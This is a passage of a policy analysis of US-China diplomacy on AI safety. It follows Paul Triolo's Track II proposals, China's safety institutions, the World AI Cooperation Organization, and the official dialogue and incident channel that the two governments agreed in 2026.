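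Despite its timing, the recommendation from Triolo's dialogue probably had little influence on Beijing, since it came late in a longer process. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces that process to the late 2010s, when a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety. Events such as the Bletchley summit later gave their concerns more standing in China.

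CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research institutes linked to the industry ministry. It mainly represents China abroad. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models but does not regulate them. CnAISDA does no testing itself, though several of its members do. Singer and colleagues think this arrangement suited Beijing because it did not have to choose one institution over the others or impose new tests on its companies.

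On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on testing frontier models and on whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. More than 70 people came, including members of American, British and Singaporean delegations, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao opened the meeting by naming misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks.

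### Triolo in Shanghai

American officials did not attend the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2025. Triolo told WIRED that month that a coalition led by China, Singapore, Britain and the European Union would now drive the work on guardrails for frontier models. He added that Elon Musk's xAI was the only leading American lab to attend.

His forecast was mostly wrong. Chinese experts kept working with British and Singaporean ones, as CnAISDA's guest list shows, but no such coalition took charge. The most important diplomatic step of the following year was the agreement between Trump and Xi. Triolo had underestimated how quickly Washington would return to the subject once an American model alarmed US officials.

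Triolo still argues for talks using a story he heard at that conference. He recalls Russell saying that the head of a US lab had told Russell the best they could hope for in the next two years was a "Chernobyl style event". A second-hand remark from an unnamed executive is poor evidence of what the labs think, but it explains some of Triolo's urgency.

Before the 2026 conference, Triolo said he would speak on a couple of panels, some of them behind closed doors. He did not expect any decisions, but he expected a better discussion than in 2025 because Mythos had alarmed the Chinese government. On a panel about international cooperation, he argued that independent organisations should test models.

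*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains Triolo's fullest praise of Chinese safety researchers. "China's AI safety community has come a long way," he wrote. Foreigners had asked for two years where China's AI safety institute was, which he now thought was the wrong question because China was dividing the work among several bodies. He was most impressed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds large models and has developed OpenCompass, a widely used set of tests. Researchers in Beijing were working out which risks to test for.

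He also described the laboratory's weaknesses. It develops models that compete with the ones it might have to judge, and he found little public evidence that it could demand access to another company's model before release.

Graylin attended the same conference and was less impressed. He reported that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that regulators still care most about politically sensitive content. Both accounts can be accurate, because Triolo was mainly describing research institutes, while Graylin was mainly describing companies and regulators. Together they suggest that China has people who could test a dangerous model but nobody who would require a company to submit one for testing.

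Graylin and Triolo differ more on loss of control. Graylin thought proposals about it were unlikely to get far in China and recommended starting with threats from criminals and terrorists. Triolo saw Chinese thinking beginning to change and called Xi's remarks on safety at the conference "groundbreaking". On the Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), Kaiser Kuo quoted Xi as ending with a call for officials to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This supports Triolo's view, though a speech is limited evidence.

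### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters (full list in Lingua Sinica, 2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not Singapore, any EU member or any major Western economy. WAICO is therefore not the coalition that Triolo had predicted.

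The "people-centered approach" in WAICO's founding agreement comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative. The organization's main work is to help developing countries use AI, and Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years.

The week before WAIC, Triolo said he expected China to announce the organisation. He does not seem to have expected it to solve the safety problem. In the same interview he said that the world would eventually need a neutral body for AI, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that the United States and China had to reach an agreement first. An organisation based in Shanghai without the United States can't be that body. When he and Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, discussed WAICO after the launch, the show's notes recorded "healthy skepticism about follow-through".

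The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) treats WAICO's launch as a sign that Beijing is more comfortable promoting non-Western aims for AI governance. Graylin accepts that China means to compete with the United Nations' AI programme, but notes that both offer developing countries much the same help. He recommends that Western countries seek observer status and take part in technical work on testing standards. They would lose little by doing so, though WAICO has yet to show that it will do any such work.

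### Whether governments listen

At the end of the October 2025 round, the delegates wrote that experts in both countries could agree where officials under political pressure could not. They were probably right, but partly because nobody would hold the experts to what they agreed. For example, a delegate who endorses shared testing methods doesn't have to persuade a security agency to reveal how it tests.

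Some of the Chinese participants are well connected in government. Xue Lan and Fu Ying are both leading figures in CnAISDA. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu is a former vice foreign minister. The participants also belong to a small circle. Xue and Yao both take part in the scientists' dialogues, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has taken part in both the Brookings dialogue and Triolo's. An American who hears the same view in three different meetings may be hearing it from the same few people.

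In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's foreign contacts had not yet led to stricter testing in China. They suspected that the government backed CnAISDA largely to gain a place in international discussions.

In October 2025, Triolo's American delegation called for official safety talks, but he says the Trump administration played down AI governance until Mythos appeared.

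## Triolo's proposals for the new official dialogue, and what the governments agreed in 2026

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026. The model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems against the attacks that Mythos made possible. By July the project covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to the model.

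A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts that after Mythos, some members of the Trump administration began to say a degree of regulation might be prudent.

Trump and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Bessent called the dialogue one of the summit's three most important achievements and said it could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Beijing gave no time frame and Washington had issued no similar statement.

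American policy was still unsettled. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

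On Differentiated Understanding, Triolo attributed the May agreement to both Mythos and Fable, but Fable came out more than three weeks after the summit. The events in June did force American officials to ask who in the government should decide whether a model is safe to release, and they had no ready answer.

### What Triolo proposed

Triolo thinks the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism", with red lines in five areas: cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and the use of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. He does not expect it to produce an arms control treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal in their July essay.

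The red lines on cyber operations, military escalation and model theft would mostly require the two governments to restrain their own spies and soldiers. Those on biosecurity and non-state groups would require them to restrain their companies, and a promise to do that means little if a government can't tell which models are dangerous.

Triolo therefore cares a great deal about who attends. There were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. Triolo said this would help only if both sides also brought "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise".

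Triolo rules out a pause in AI development. He said in July that nobody would agree to one, and that if they did, they would not know how to decide when to start again. That decision would be difficult, but governments could agree to end a pause once developers passed a particular safety test, and agreeing on tests is much of what Triolo wants from the dialogue. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to discuss slowing frontier development, which need not mean stopping it.

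Triolo instead wants a "minimally viable framework" for governing advanced models. He called the dialogue the last chance to get one because he estimates that the two countries have 90 per cent of "the action" in AI, and because he expects recursive self-improvement to go ahead whether or not they have agreed on a framework. He thinks the neutral international body he wants later should be outside government but have close ties to it, since governments employ too few people who understand the technology.

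### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society roadmap is Triolo's most detailed account of how the dialogue might work. He said in July that he and Graylin wrote it, so it is better evidence of his own views than its wording suggests.

Triolo and Graylin accept that the two governments distrust each other, but argue that bureaucracy may be the more immediate obstacle. In both countries, the people who can test a frontier model have little power to act on the results, and the agencies with that power lack the skill to test. Because of this "expertise-authority gap", as they call it, two presidents can sincerely endorse cooperation and still end up with "a channel rather than a process".

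They divide the work of governing frontier models into five functions. These are the main bodies they connect with each:

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department, for nuclear and radiological risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutes |
| Judging threats to national security | National Security Agency (NSA), Office of the National Cyber Director, the cybersecurity agency CISA | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
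| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | Treasury; State Department | Foreign Ministry; Commerce Ministry, on trade |
| Political approval | The president | Xi and the senior leaders who advise him |

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, and five leading American companies let it evaluate theirs. But those arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, because Burns had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order.

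The Cyberspace Administration, China's main regulator for AI services, requires companies to register their services and submit security assessments. Its expertise is in online content and data. The institutes that know more about dangerous capabilities can't order a company to do anything, and they don't appear to work as closely with the labs as CAISI does.

Triolo and Graylin expect a layered arrangement to take at least one to two years to build. Technical bodies, supervised by diplomats and security officials, would compare how they test models. The governments would also adopt narrow confidence-building measures, starting with ones on the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology. They would address recursive self-improvement and loss of control only "in the most optimistic scenario".

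That timetable is hard to reconcile with Triolo's urgency. In June he thought a self-improvement "moment" might be less than a year away. If so, the roadmap may postpone discussion of the danger that worries him most until it is too late. He and Graylin could reply that governments that can't yet agree on how to test an ordinary model have no hope of agreeing on how to supervise one that improves itself. That is probably true, but it makes the "last chance" look slimmer than he suggests.

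Starting with cyberattacks may also be a mistake. Mythos made the subject urgent, but Triolo and Graylin themselves call it particularly sensitive, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing intellectual property. According to CSIS, Trump said after the May summit that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had brought up American ones. Triolo and Graylin think biological and nuclear risks could be easier, since neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire such weapons.

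### Who could agree on a cyber test, and who could enforce it

If the two governments wanted a common test of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, they could use the roadmap to work out who would have to do what.

On the American side, CAISI could discuss how to design the test but could say little about the score at which a model counts as dangerous, because the June order puts national security agencies in charge of that benchmark and keeps it classified. The NSA will know the threshold, but Triolo and Graylin doubt that an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of talks. If a model failed, nobody would have clear authority to stop its release, because the pre-release review is voluntary for companies. The Commerce Department could restrict foreign access, as the government did with Fable, but that power exists to keep technology from foreigners and is an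 awkward way to protect Americans from a model built at home.

On the Chinese side, the Shanghai AI Laboratory could help design the test. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has the skills, but the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration could then make the test part of its registration process, so China is closer than the United States to being able to enforce one. However, registration may not stop a company from publishing an open-weight model for anyone to download. Triolo said in July that Beijing was still working out which models to control and how.

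Neither government would likely let the other test its best models. Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, which officials in Washington can easily take as an attempt to acquire American technology. The most realistic outcome is a shared method that each country applies to its own models, with no way for the other to check the results.

Some of this is guesswork, because outsiders see little of how Chinese agencies divide their work. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan likewise calls parts of his map of the Chinese bureaucracy informed speculation.

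### Red lines or best practices

MacCarthy and Schonander think Triolo's red lines go beyond what the next phase of talks can achieve. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would have to give anything up in return for the other's actions. Red lines might follow once the two governments had rebuilt some trust.

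Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that each government should make AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help good safety techniques spread. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Sheehan writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. American officials wouldn't have to believe Chinese promises, because a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

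Parallel action suits accidents, since labs have strong reasons to want better safeguards against losing control of their own models. It works less well against misuse because, as Kyle Chan points out, criminals can switch to the other country's models. Acting "regardless of what the other does" is therefore not enough, and the United States needs China to act as well. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

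McGuire opposes Triolo on export controls but, like him, wants the talks to produce commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire as wanting agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". McGuire expects China to agree because of the American lead, while Triolo relies on a shared fear of what the models can do.

Triolo's approach had some support in China. Around the time of the May summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that mutually acceptable red lines would be key to limiting AI's role in controlling nuclear weapons, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun's colleague Xiao Qian was more cautious and called a sweeping framework "unrealistic". Xiao preferred narrow projects such as exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents, partly because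 a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

The record of earlier US-China agreements is discouraging. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalled in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the two militaries already had an emergency telephone line when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. The US defense secretary tried to use it, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel also described a 2015 agreement not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. It was short-lived, and neither government trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. A red line on model theft would face much the same problem.

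### What the experts thought feasible

In 2026, Kimmel also polled six people from AI safety and Track II dialogues and seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China. They rated twelve possible topics for official talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that the talks could make meaningful progress, and separately on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

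Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials, however, put only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost everything. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led the list:

- the risk that models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
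- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Two of Triolo's five red lines, on biosecurity and non-state groups, closely match leading topics. The one on military escalation overlaps with nuclear risk. The one on cyber operations is a weaker match, because the only cyber project the former officials rated as feasible was defensive. Model theft, the subject of the fifth, is not a leading topic.

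The thirteen people Kimmel found through professional contacts and referrals can't represent either profession. But the gap between the groups is worth taking seriously, because the former officials had seen such talks fail. Triolo spent decades in government but now works on the Track II side, and his hopes for red lines are closer to that side's optimism.

### What the governments agreed from September

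The first session took place in New York around 20 September, four months after the Beijing summit. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and that the talks left out chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

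Xi then made a state visit to Washington. He and Trump agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

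On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which helps run Triolo's Track II dialogue. He expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 17 November it was still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session. The leaders' conversation may have taken its place, or officials may have met without announcing it.

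Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to only activating the system. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The phrase resembles Triolo's "minimally viable framework", though neither government seems to have published a list of them.

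The incident channel is the part of Triolo's crisis mechanism that the governments have come closest to building, but by mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Their promise about military decisions is the closest they have come to one of his red lines. They have announced no such promises on cyber operations, biosecurity or model theft, and keeping models away from non-state groups is still only an aim, which Bessent stated in May. Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices is closer to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended than to Triolo's proposals.

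Placing the dialogue under Bessent and He Lifeng also fits poorly with the roadmap. Both have direct access to their presidents, but they deal with each other mainly on trade. Triolo and Graylin had warned that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate the many agencies with a stake in AI, and that China's Commerce Ministry lacked the authority to make the country's security and industrial agencies comply. A quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks.

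The international body Triolo proposed looks further from being created. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Triolo does not seem to have published a reaction to the September or November agreements. In July he said it would be important to see who took part in the dialogue and how quickly it produced results. Four months later the two governments had formally agreed on an incident channel, but it was still unclear whether either had included the people who test models in the dialogue.
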